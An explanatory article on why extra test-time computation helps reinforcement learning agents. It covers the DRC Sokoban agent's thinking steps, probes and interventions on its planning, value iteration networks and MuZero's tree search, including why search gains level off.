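# Test-time computation and latent lookahead in reinforcement learning agents: why more computation steps improve performance

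## What a computation step is, and what lookahead means inside a network

Test-time computation is the computation a neural network performs while choosing an action after training has ended, when its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. Some game-playing agents choose better when they get more of it. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, then made them wait for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle. During the wait, an agent saw the same board at every step and could not change it. The agents then played as usual, and their success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles rose by about 5%.

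During the wait, the network received no new data and its weights did not change, so the improvement must have come from further computation on a board it had already seen. The leading explanation is that the network holds a plan of future moves in its internal activity, and that each extra round of computation extends or corrects this plan. Testing this explanation requires defining some terms first, partly because researchers use "planning" to mean several different things.

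### Agents, networks and ticks

An agent is a program that receives observations from an environment and sends back actions. In reinforcement learning it also receives a reward, which is just a number, after each action, and training adjusts its weights so that it collects more reward over time. The quantity to maximise is the return,

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R_t is the reward at time t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Sokoban agent's network has two outputs. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action. Its value is an estimate of the return that the agent will collect from now on if it keeps following that policy.

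A model, in this field, is something that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. A model-based agent has one as an identifiable component and uses it to choose actions or to train. A model-free agent learns its policy and value directly from rewards, and nobody has built a predictor of the environment into it. (Training might still produce something like a predictor somewhere in the weights. Much of the research on these agents is about whether it does.)

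A convolutional layer computes new activations for each square of a board from that square and its near neighbours, using the same weights at every position. An attention layer lets each item, such as a word or a stored memory, take in a weighted mixture of information from the other items, with weights computed from the items' contents. A recurrent network can use any kind of layer, and it carries some activations, called its hidden state, from one update to the next.

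Guez and colleagues called their agent DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It is a stack of D recurrent convolutional layers, and the whole stack runs N times on each observation before the agent acts. If i_t is the encoded observation, s_{t−1} the hidden state left over from the previous environment step, and f one pass through the stack, then for N = 3

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).

Each application of f is a tick. The version that most later work studies, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, so it runs nine layers of computation in sequence before every move. A thinking step is an environment step on which the agent sees the same observation again and does not act, and it gives the network three more ticks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave a DRC(3,3) agent five thinking steps, or fifteen extra ticks.

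Every tick uses the same weights, so the network can run for more ticks than it did in training. The hidden state also carries over from one move to the next, so an unfinished computation can continue while the agent plays. Some newer policies similarly reuse a block of layers with the same weights, and each application of the block is called a loop.

The convolutions give a rough reason to expect that ticks might matter. Each kernel is three squares wide, so a single convolution moves information by one square. Information about a distant corner therefore needs several convolutions to reach the square where it is relevant. The reason is only rough because the DRC also has a shortcut that feeds a pooled summary of the whole board back into each layer.

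### Three experiments that people confuse

Researchers can find that more computation helps by training networks with more steps, giving a trained network extra steps, or running a search program around the network. These experiments support different conclusions.

Guez and colleagues trained networks with different values of D and N and compared them. On medium-difficulty Sokoban levels, DRC(9,1), with nine separate layers that each run once, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but eventually solved 94% of levels, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Both perform nine layer updates in sequence per move. DRC(3,3) did better than the small DRC(1,1), but it has around 300,000 more parameters and needs about three times the computation. Results like these show which architecture learns well, but they can't show that a particular trained network uses its later ticks to look further ahead, because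 changing the number of steps before training changes the learned weights.

Adding steps only after training removes that problem. The weights and the observation stay the same and only the number of ticks differs, so the extra ticks must have caused any gain. Guez and colleagues also tested a simpler recurrent network, without convolutions, with the same forced wait and saw no such improvement, so waiting doesn't automatically help every network with a hidden state. It is still unclear what the ticks do. They may lengthen a plan, or they may just let the hidden state, which starts every puzzle blank, settle into the range where the network works well. Either would raise the success rate. A null result would also be ambiguous, because a network that completes its plan within the usual ticks would gain nothing from more.

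Then there is outside search, where a program tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to suggest which ones deserve attention. Guez and colleagues report a case on their hardest levels. Levin tree search, with a DRC(1,1) policy to guide it, solved 94% of them in 10 hours of evaluation, while a DRC(9,1) with no search program solved 80% in under 48 minutes. In the search program the lookahead is in plain sight, written by a programmer. Its success is evidence that search pays off in Sokoban and that the policy is a decent guide. It is no evidence at all about lookahead inside the network, since a purely reflexive policy can guide a search perfectly well. (Nor do the two figures isolate the value of search, because the networks differ as well.)

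### A plan without a search

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) criticized the 2019 paper for claiming internal planning without saying precisely what that meant, and they distinguished plans from search. A plan is a sequence of future actions. Search is the process of generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating the predicted outcome of each, and selecting the best. A third concept, lookahead, is computing the consequences of future actions. It is latent when it happens inside a network's activations, without an external simulator or search program.

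*Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) describes a system built to plan without search. The network encodes the current observation and the desired one as vectors, z_0 and z_g. One component proposes a short chunk of actions leading from z_0 toward z_g, and another predicts the vector that would result from those actions. The first component then proposes the next chunk, starting from the predicted vector, and the procedure repeats for five rounds, enough to cover 25 environment steps. This produces a plan through lookahead, because each chunk after the first depends on the predicted consequences of the one before. It isn't search, because the system never generates a second plan to compare with the first. If the opening chunk leads somewhere bad, the procedure has no alternative to use instead.

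In principle, a network could also form a plan without lookahead. If it had trained on enough similar boards, it might produce a whole route by recognition, much as a commuter can list the turns on the way home without working out where each one leads.

In the waiting experiment, extra ticks would help a network that searches by letting it compare more candidates, but they would also help a network that builds a single plan by letting it extend that plan. The gain alone therefore can't show which mechanism a network uses, and researchers still dispute which description fits the DRC.

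### Two definitions of planning

The traditional definition is based on mechanism, and counts an agent as planning if it consults an explicit model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a typical version. A decision-time planner uses its model while acting, to evaluate possible futures and pick the most promising action, whereas a background planner uses its model to improve itself when it is not interacting with the environment. Only decision-time planning is relevant to why waiting helps. MuZero, which runs a hand-designed tree search over a learned model, plans by this definition. A DRC does not, whatever experiments show, because it has no explicit model.

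Guez and colleagues thought this settled too much in advance. Suppose someone trains a deep network to imitate a planner and it does so with near-perfect fidelity. Should a definition exclude it? They proposed to go by behaviour instead and named three marks of an agent that plans:

- It generalises across a huge space of situations. A simple function has trouble storing the value of every chess position, but a planner can work out the value of the position in front of it.
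- It learns from little data, on the intuition that the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every position.
- It makes good use of additional thinking time.

Bush and colleagues caution that all of this behaviour might come from complex learned heuristics that happen to look like planning in the environments tested so far. For instance, a convolutional network applies whatever it learns in one part of the board to every other part, which should help it generalise even without planning.

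Their own definition is a compromise that drops the explicit model but keeps conditions on what happens inside the network. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. This is probably the most useful of the definitions for explaining the waiting result, because researchers can look for each condition in the activations. Evaluation is the hardest condition to test, since a plan might change from tick to tick either because the network predicted a bad outcome or because a slow computation hadn't finished yet.

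### Sokoban, and one move that can't be undone

Sokoban is played on a grid of walls, floor, boxes and target squares. The agent moves up, down, left or right. If it steps into a square that holds a box, the box slides one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It wins by getting every box onto a target. The research levels have an 8×8 playing area with four boxes and four targets.

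In the Sokoban set-up used by both Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of −0.01 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing a box off a target, and +10 for finishing the level. Episodes last at most about 120 steps. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

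The difficulty comes largely from the missing pull. Here is a cut-down version, with two boxes, of a kind of position that Bush and colleagues built by hand (# is wall, @ the agent, $ a box and . a target):

```
#########
#   #####
#   #####
# @$. $.#
#   #####
#########
```

A step to the right pushes the nearer box onto a target and earns 1 immediately, but it makes the level unsolvable. The box now blocks the corridor, the agent can't get behind it to push it back out, and pushing it deeper only jams it against the other box. If the agent then wanders until time runs out, it ends the episode with a total of about −0.2. To solve the level, the agent first walks around the nearer box and pushes it up, out of the way. It then enters the corridor, pushes the far box onto a target, and comes back to do the same with the first box. This takes 17 moves and earns about 11.8.

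The agent can't detect the trap from the squares next to it. The reason not to push is at the far end of the corridor, so a longer corridor puts it further away. An agent that acts before its computation has connected the far end to the squares beside it will take the easy point. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels of this type. Their trained agent solved none when it acted immediately, but it solved the vast majority when it took thinking steps first.

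### Probes and interventions

That result fits latent lookahead, but it only describes the network's behaviour. To look inside the network, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that learn to predict some concept from the network's activations. Bush and colleagues used a probe that takes the 32 activations at a single board square and predicts which way a box will next leave that square: up, down, left, right or never. It computes a score w_k · g for each class k, where g is the vector of activations and w_k is a vector of learned weights, and picks the class with the highest score. With only 160 weights, such a probe can't compute much by itself. They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and it did far worse, so the network must have already computed most of what the probe needs to predict the box's path.

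Even a perfect probe doesn't show whether the network uses the value being read. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example, a network that adds three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third input alone. The output copies the second unit and does not depend on the other two. For inputs 3, 4 and 5, the units hold 7, 12 and 5. A probe on the first unit can read the sum of the first two inputs without error for any inputs, but overwriting the 7 with 100 would still leave the output at 12.

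An intervention deliberately changes activations or weights to see whether behaviour changes with them. Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector w_k to the activations at chosen squares, in levels where the agent could take either a short route or a long one. They marked the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the matching direction. When they did this at the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8%. This control should always be run, because a large enough change to the activations changes behaviour whatever it encodes.

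A probe can predict an agent's behaviour well even when intervening on the network along the probe's direction rarely changes that behaviour as intended. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the agent's future direction on each square, and it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 72.3 out of 100. Interventions using that probe changed the agent's action as intended only 7.1% of the time on average. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4, and interventions using it succeeded 49.3% of the time. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into separate features and similarly finds that some features change a probe's output without changing the model's behaviour.

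A failed intervention is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The 7.1% rises to 20.7% under a more lenient test that counts success with any of several alternative directions. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later edited the same network directly, without a probe, by changing the individual channels that carry the agent's future moves. This changed the agent's action 53.2% of the time. They add that these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and that they did not exclude the moments when it was. So the network was using the information at least some of the time, and the earlier edit was a poor way to alter it.

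A successful intervention can establish that a stored plan drives the agent's moves, but not how the network arrived at that plan. A route produced by recognition would steer the agent just as well as one the network had compared with alternatives. To learn how the network formed the plan, researchers have to follow it from one tick to the next or examine the weights that carry it forward.

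## Networks built to look ahead: value iteration networks and MuZero

More iterations of value iteration, a planning algorithm that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s, provably give deeper lookahead, while the same claim about the DRC's ticks is a hypothesis. Value iteration networks build this algorithm into their layers, and MuZero runs a hand-written search over a learned model of its environment, so the designers of both know what an extra step is supposed to compute. This makes both systems useful references for how gains from lookahead behave and why they stop.

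### One update is one step of lookahead

Value iteration needs a full description of the environment: the reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s'|s,a) that the action leads to state s'. It keeps a number V(s) for every state, an estimate of the best return available from there. The initial estimate V_0 can be anything, such as 0 everywhere. Each update then recomputes the estimate for every state at once:

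V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_k(s')]

In words: for each action, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the action leads, then keep the best total.

V_1(s) is the best total from a single action, with V_0 standing in for everything afterwards. V_2(s) is the best total from an action followed by V_1, and V_1 already includes the best next action, so V_2 covers two actions and then V_0. Continuing in this way gives

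V_k(s) = max E[r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^{k−1}r_{k−1} + γ^k V_0(s_k)]

where r_0 to r_{k−1} are the rewards on the next k steps, s_k is the state after them, and E averages over chance. The maximum runs over every way of choosing the k actions, including ways that react to chance events as they happen. So k updates equal an optimal lookahead of exactly k steps, ending in the initial estimate. Rewards further away can affect V_k only if V_0 already reflects them.

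The formula multiplies V_0 by γ^k, so errors in the initial estimate fade as k grows. Suppose two estimates differ by at most ε at any state. After one update of each they differ by at most γε, because both updates use the same rewards, average the next values with the same weights, and then take a maximum, which can't widen the gap. The true optimal values V* don't change under the update. The gap between V_k and V* therefore shrinks by at least a factor γ each time, a property that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls a contraction. After k updates,

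max_s |V_k(s) − V*(s)| ≤ γ^k max_s |V_0(s) − V*(s)|.

Cutting this bound to a tenth of its starting size takes 22 updates with γ = 0.9 and 230 with γ = 0.99.

### A corridor worked by hand

Take a corridor of five squares. Stepping into square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. The agent can go left or right, and going left from square 1 leaves it where it is. With γ = 0.9 and V_0 = 0, the updates give these values:

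| Updates | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The reward spreads backwards by one square per update. During the first three updates, left and right both score 0 at square 1, and an agent standing there could only guess. The fourth update compares 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going right with 0 for going left, and the choice is settled. In the fifth update right still scores 0.729 and left scores 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. None of the values changes any more, so no number of further updates can change the decision. (The largest error in the table is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the first four rows, exactly what the bound allows, and then it drops to zero.)

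The agent's choice can also settle while the values are still changing. In a version of the corridor where the episode never ends and the agent earns 1 for every step into square 5 or spent there, the value of square 1 climbs toward 7.29 and the value of square 5 toward 10. It takes 66 updates to bring every value within 0.01 of its limit. The agent at square 1 still picks the right direction from the fourth update onward, since square 2 is always one step nearer the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a keep-or-replace decision in which the best choice settles at the second update, long before the values are close to their limits.

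Suppose the original corridor also has a reward of 0.5 for leaving by the left end, which also ends the episode. With one, two or three updates, the agent at square 1 leaves and collects 0.5. With four, it walks right, because the value of doing so is 0.729. The left exit is similar to the Sokoban trap in which an easy push ruins the level. The agent's performance from square 1 doesn't improve gradually, but jumps at the fourth update. Over many levels with rewards at different distances, these jumps would average out into a smooth curve of performance against updates, which rises and then flattens once the number of updates exceeds the longest distance that matters.

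### The update as a convolution

On a grid, an action can only lead to a nearby square, so the sum over next states involves only a small patch of values, and a convolution can compute it. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) used this to build value iteration into a neural network (VIN). The convolution has one channel for each of the planner's internal actions. Each channel computes its action's score at every square, and the kernel weights serve as the discounted transition probabilities. The network takes the maximum across channels to get the new values, then feeds them back into the same convolution together with the rewards. Repeating this K times performs K iterations of the algorithm.

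The algorithm supplies only the structure. The network has to learn the kernel weights and a second small convolutional network that turns a picture of the map into a reward for each square. Tamar and colleagues trained all of it together by imitation, on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths each. At every position along a path, the network predicted which of eight directions the path takes next, using only the action scores at the agent's own square. Information about a distant goal could therefore reach the decision only through the iterations.

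The value iteration network was trained without any examples of what its reward map should look like. After training, the map was very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere, and the resulting values sloped up toward the goal around the obstacles. These maps are decent evidence that the network learned to perform value iteration, which the architecture allows but doesn't guarantee, since training could have found another use for the same layers.

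Tamar and colleagues increased K with the size of the map, using 10 iterations for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28. They relied on the corridor argument that if the goal is L steps away, the decision can't depend on the goal's location with fewer than L iterations. Crossing an empty 28×28 map from corner to corner takes 27 diagonal moves, so K = 36 leaves nine iterations for detours.

On new 8×8 maps, the VIN reached the goal in 99.6% of cases, compared with 97.9% for an ordinary convolutional network with five convolution layers. On 28×28 maps, the VIN's success rate was 97% and the ordinary network's was 74.2%. The ordinary network predicted individual moves almost as well as the VIN on the large maps, but its mistakes more often kept it from reaching the goal.

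The VIN is also much deeper, so depth alone might explain the gap. Tamar and colleagues tested this by giving each of the K iterations its own weights, which keeps the depth but removes the repetition. On 16×16 maps, success fell from 99.3% to 95.6% with the full training data, and from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of it. Learning one step and repeating it seems to take less data than learning twenty separate steps.

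Another variant first plans on a copy of the map at half the resolution, where each iteration carries information twice as far, and then passes the rough values to the full-size planner. On 28×28 maps, this network reached 98.1% with K = 16, while the standard one needed K = 36. More iterations help on this task because they carry information farther across the map, so a design that covers more distance per iteration needs fewer of them.

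Lookahead also helps only when the task requires it. Tamar and colleagues trained a VIN to follow links through a children's edition of Wikipedia toward a target page. Starting from the root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, and a network without planning succeeded on 1,025. Starting from random pages, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the other network on 304. The encyclopedia is a tree of categories, so the links on the root page indicate which way the target lies. From a random page, the agent may first have to go back up the tree, and no nearby link appears to lead to the target.

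### From 36 iterations to 5,000

If iterations buy reach, a VIN with more of them should solve longer mazes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, found that the original design does nearly the opposite. They trained networks with different numbers of iterations (which they call layers) on 25×25 mazes and grouped the results by the length of the shortest path:

| Network | Iterations | Paths of 1–60 | Paths of 60–130 | Paths of 130–230 |
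|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| VIN | 150 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 150 | 97.8% | 89.6% | 75.4% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

The collapse at 150 iterations is a failure of training. Training works by passing a correction signal, the gradient, backwards through every iteration, and over a long chain the signal tends to vanish or explode. The highway version adds shortcuts that carry values past whole blocks of iterations, tries out varied actions inside the planner during training, and discards the resulting values where they are worse than the ordinary update's. With those changes, extra iterations help most on the longest paths, which is where the theory puts the benefit. (The 60-iteration network still solves a fifth of the mazes with paths over 130.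 Turns on the spot presumably count as moves here, so these paths cross fewer squares than their length suggests.)

A second weakness of the original design is that it uses the same kernel at every square, so the planner can only make walls unrewarding and cannot represent them as blocking a move. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that VINs don't fully learn to rule out impossible moves, and that the agent often gets stuck where no neighbouring square looks better.

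Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, gave each square its own kernel, computed from the map around it. For a maze whose shortest path has length l, they also trained the network to give the right move at iteration l and at regularly spaced later iterations. As in the corridor, the answer should be available once the information has had time to arrive, and further updates should not change it. When they trained the network to give the right move at every iteration, including those before l, it performed worse than a network trained without any of these extra signals.

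Their network ran 5,000 iterations on 100×100 mazes. It reached the goal in 99.98% of mazes with paths up to 600 moves, 99.56% with paths of 600 to 1,200, and 88.65% with paths of 1,200 to 1,800. The original VIN reached the goal in 45% of mazes in the shortest group and none in the others. On 35×35 mazes, their network did much better with 300 iterations than with 100 on paths of length 200, and it needed 600 to do well on paths of length 300. An older recurrent design, the gated path planning network, did not clearly improve with more iterations on the same task, so adding iterations helps only if each one performs something close to the right update.

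All these comparisons are between separately trained networks, so they don't show what happens when a trained VIN runs for more iterations than it was trained with. Extra iterations don't make exact value iteration worse, but a trained VIN has no such guarantee. The proof relies on kernel weights that add up to γ, a discount factor below 1, and the original network doesn't constrain its learned weights to add up to less than 1.

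### MuZero's model and its search

A value iteration network updates the value of every state on every iteration, which works when the states are squares on a map. A chess program can't store a value for every position, so it has to examine a small selection of possible move sequences.

AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, does this with a tree search that runs inside a perfect simulator of the rules, while a network suggests moves and estimates values. Its successor MuZero has no simulator. As *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains, it predicts the transitions during search with a network. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), describe its main idea as predicting only those aspects of the future that matter for planning. The model has three parts:

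- An encoder turns the observations so far into a vector, s^0 = h(o_1, …, o_t).
- A dynamics function takes a vector and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next vector, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k−1}, a^{k−1}).
- A prediction function returns a policy and a value for any vector, (π^k, v^k) = f(s^k).

In training, the program takes a sequence of stored play, applies g to the actions the agent took, and adjusts the weights so that the predicted rewards, values and policies match what happened. Training does not require the vectors to resemble the board. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained their version of MuZero to predict five steps ahead.

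To choose a move, the search builds a tree of imagined futures from s^0, one simulation at a time. A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c · π(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average return that earlier simulations found for the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N counts visits, π is the network's policy, and c stays close to 1.25 until the visits reach the thousands. When the walk reaches an action it hasn't tried, the model predicts the result and the program adds a node to the tree. The program then averages the predicted rewards and the new node's value into Q for every action along the path. After a set number of simulations, the agent in play takes the action with the most visits at the root.

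The second term of the score favors actions with few visits, weighted by the probability the policy network gives them. Suppose 16 simulations have passed through a state with two actions. One has a policy probability of 0.8, 15 visits and Q = 0.5, so it scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 4/16 = 0.75. The other has a probability of 0.2, one visit and Q = 0.3, and scores 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.8, so the next simulation tries it. If the policy had given it a probability of 0.02, it would have scored only 0.35, and the next simulation would have tried the first action instead.

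More computation in MuZero means more simulations, which don't necessarily make the search deeper. In a game with five actions, covering every sequence takes 5 simulations for one move, 30 for two, 155 for three and 780 for four. The search can go deeper than this only by leaving most of the tree unexplored, and the network's policy largely determines which parts it skips. The lookahead is not latent, because a hand-written program determines which futures to predict and how to combine the results.

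### What a larger search budget bought

Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on eight tasks: Sokoban, 9×9 Go, three video games and three simulated control problems. A version that searched during training but chose its test moves directly from the policy solved 85% of Sokoban levels, compared with 97% for the full system. In Go, it won 40% of its games against a strong amateur-level program, while the full system won 72%. Those gaps are large, but across all eight tasks it achieved a median of 90.3% of the full system's score, on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0. Most of the benefit of search comes during training, where it supplies better moves for the policy to imitate and better games to learn from.

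They then took trained agents for every task except Go and changed only the number of simulations at test time, the same kind of test as making the DRC wait. The agents had trained with 10 simulations per move in Minipacman (a small maze game with ghosts), 25 in Sokoban and 50 elsewhere. Using the same number of simulations as in training raised performance by 7.4 percentage points over no search. Using 625 left the median score 4.7 points lower than using the training number. Sokoban and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) improved slightly with more simulations, Minipacman got worse, and the other four tasks showed no overall effect. Hamrick and colleagues note that Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that extra search helps in Go.

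They varied search depth only in training, capping the tree at 1, 2, 3 or 5 moves or leaving it unlimited, and tested the resulting policies without search. In most tasks the cap made little difference. Two moves were enough for reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go, although deeper trees did help there. Training with a two-move search can produce a policy that looks further ahead than two moves, because the value estimates at the leaves summarise what comes later and improve as training goes on. In the k-step formula, this amounts to repeatedly replacing V_0 with a better estimate.

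### Why the gains run out

Errors in the learned model might limit the benefit of a larger search. If a model predicted each step correctly with probability 0.98, it would get a whole five-step sequence right 90% of the time but a thirty-step sequence only 55% of the time, so the deeper parts of a large tree would be less reliable. To measure this effect, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator and left the rest of the agent unchanged. Results improved somewhat, but budgets of 25, 125 and 625 simulations beat the baseline by a median of only about 2 percentage points. The score on Ms. Pacman more than doubled, though the simulator also gave the search information that a player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

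Even with a perfect model, extra search doesn't help in most of these tasks, and errors in the value estimates are a large part of the reason. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action without consulting the policy and picks the one with the highest value. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to evaluate each of the five actions once, but the resulting choices were far worse than following the policy with no search. Their explanation is that the value function learned from positions the agent tends to reach, so its errors are larger after moves the agent would rarely make. Picking the highest value makes this worse, because overestimating just one of four bad actions can be enough for it to beat the good one. A bigger search evaluates more positions, so it has more chances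 to find an overestimate.

Both sources of error appeared when Minipacman agents faced unfamiliar mazes. With the learned model, performance rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the real simulator, the decline began at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator reproduces the game's rules exactly, that later decline must come from errors in the value estimates and the policy.

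*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) tested MuZero's reliance on its policy by running the search with and without the policy's guidance on Cart Pole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Without that guidance, MuZero's learned model supported some planning but did much worse than the true model, and more simulations didn't close the gap quickly. The policy apparently helps by keeping the search close to behaviour that the model has learned about.

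There is a version of the value iteration bound that allows for such errors. *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives the shortfall from optimal performance after N approximate updates as at most

Cδ/(1−γ)² + γ^N V_max,

where δ measures the error of the updates, C is a constant and V_max is the largest possible value. The second term is the familiar one and shrinks with every update. The first doesn't depend on N, and with γ = 0.9 it multiplies the error by 100. MuZero's tree search isn't value iteration, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but it explains why improvement can level off short of the optimum. It doesn't predict the declines at 625 simulations. Those fit better with a search that has moved into positions where δ itself is larger.

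*Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies tree search to a language model solving mathematics problems, using a learned value estimate to choose among partial solutions. The search needs no dynamics model because the result of adding text to a partial solution is already known. With the weights fixed, accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition problems, rose from about 30% with one simulation to about 56% with 128. Most of the improvement came within the first 4 to 16 simulations. Errors in predicting the next state can't explain why the gains flattened, and the paper attributes this to the search settling on a few promising branches.

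Hamrick and colleagues suspect that, when training and test conditions match, spare computation is often better used for further training on stored experience. A variant of MuZero does this, and in DeepMind's (2020) Atari tests, 90% of its use of the learned model was for re-planning past episodes.

MuZero applies the same hand-written search rule however accurate its predictions are in the current position. *Thinker* (Chung et al., 2023) also uses a learned world model, but replaces the fixed rule with a learned policy for trying imaginary actions in that model. The agent must also learn how to refine these imagined sequences and use them to choose a real action. Some earlier methods improved imagined sequences by maximising imagined rewards, which can favour plans that exploit the model's mistakes. Thinker trains on real rewards, so a sequence that looks good only inside the model earns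 nothing. This encourages the agent to learn how far to rely on its model, at least in situations like those it trained on. Unlike the DRC, Thinker has an explicit model.

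## The Sokoban agent that solves more levels when given time to think

Guez and colleagues built the DRC from standard network parts, with no world model or search rule, and trained it on rewards alone, so it had to learn any useful computation it performs during its ticks. They suspected that such a network could still learn to plan. They compared it on Sokoban with several networks whose layers imitate a planner, and it beat all of them.

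### From the picture to the move

The agent receives the board as an 80×80-pixel image. An encoder with two convolutional layers reduces the image to a 10×10 grid, the encoded observation i_t. Each cell corresponds to one square of the board (including the outer wall) and contains 32 numbers.

The encoded observation then goes to a stack of ConvLSTM layers. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional version of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design. Each layer keeps two grids of the same size as i_t: a memory c, and an output h that other layers can read. On every tick it updates both:

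c_new = k ⊙ c_old + w ⊙ tanh(u)

h_new = r ⊙ tanh(c_new)

Here ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry, tanh maps any number into the range −1 to 1, and u is the proposed new content. The grids k, w and r are gates, with entries between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write, and how much of the result to pass on. The layer computes u and the gates with 3×3 convolutions over its inputs. Where k is near 1 and w is near 0, a square's memory barely changes during the tick, even if the layer is rewriting the square next to it.

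Each layer's inputs include the encoded board, its own output from the previous tick, and the output that the layer below has just computed. The bottom layer instead receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. Each layer also gets a summary of the whole board. To produce it, the network takes the mean and maximum of every channel in the layer's previous output, mixes them with learned weights, and copies the result to every square.

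The hidden state s consists of the memories and outputs of all the layers. In a DRC(3,3), it contains 19,200 numbers, and every tick updates all of them.

The network computes the move probabilities and the value only after the last tick of an environment step. It combines the top layer's output with the encoded board and passes the result through a layer of 256 units.

Within a tick, the second layer takes the first layer's new output as input, and the third takes the second's. Information can therefore move three squares per tick and nine per environment step, enough to cross the 8×8 playing area in a straight line. But a box's route may wind around walls, and if the network computes routes square by square, as value iteration did in the corridor, nine convolutions may not be enough for a long route. The summary of the whole board reaches every square in one tick, but it loses most of the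 detail about where things are. When Guez and colleagues removed the summary, the network learned more slowly at first but eventually performed just as well.

### Training, and the networks it beat

The training method adjusts the weights in proportion to

(g_t − v_t) ∇log π(a_t),

where g_t is an estimate of the return after the action a_t, v_t is the network's own value estimate, and ∇log π(a_t) is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. An action that turns out better than expected becomes more likely, and a disappointing one becomes less likely. The method carries this correction back through up to 20 environment steps, or 60 ticks in a DRC(3,3). Training can therefore reinforce a computation that pays off several moves later, although nothing in it asks for a plan.

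Guez and colleagues generated the levels at random, sorted them by difficulty, and released them as the Boxoban levels. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) still uses them. The easiest set, called unfiltered, has 900,000 training levels. For the medium set, they trained a DRC(1,1) whose hidden state they wiped at every step, and kept the levels that it failed ten times. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) failed ten times. Because the medium levels were chosen as ones that a small network with no memory of its earlier computation could not solve, they are a good place to look for gains from extra ticks, but the gains there will be larger than on typical levels.

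These are the success rates on new unfiltered levels after two amounts of training:

| Network | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3), without convolutions | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

The ResNet is a deep convolutional network with shortcuts between its layers and no hidden state. I2A uses a learned model to simulate 15 steps ahead, and ATreeC arranges its layers like a search tree. I2A had solved 90% of levels in its original tests, where levels were unlimited and its designers had trained its learned model beforehand.

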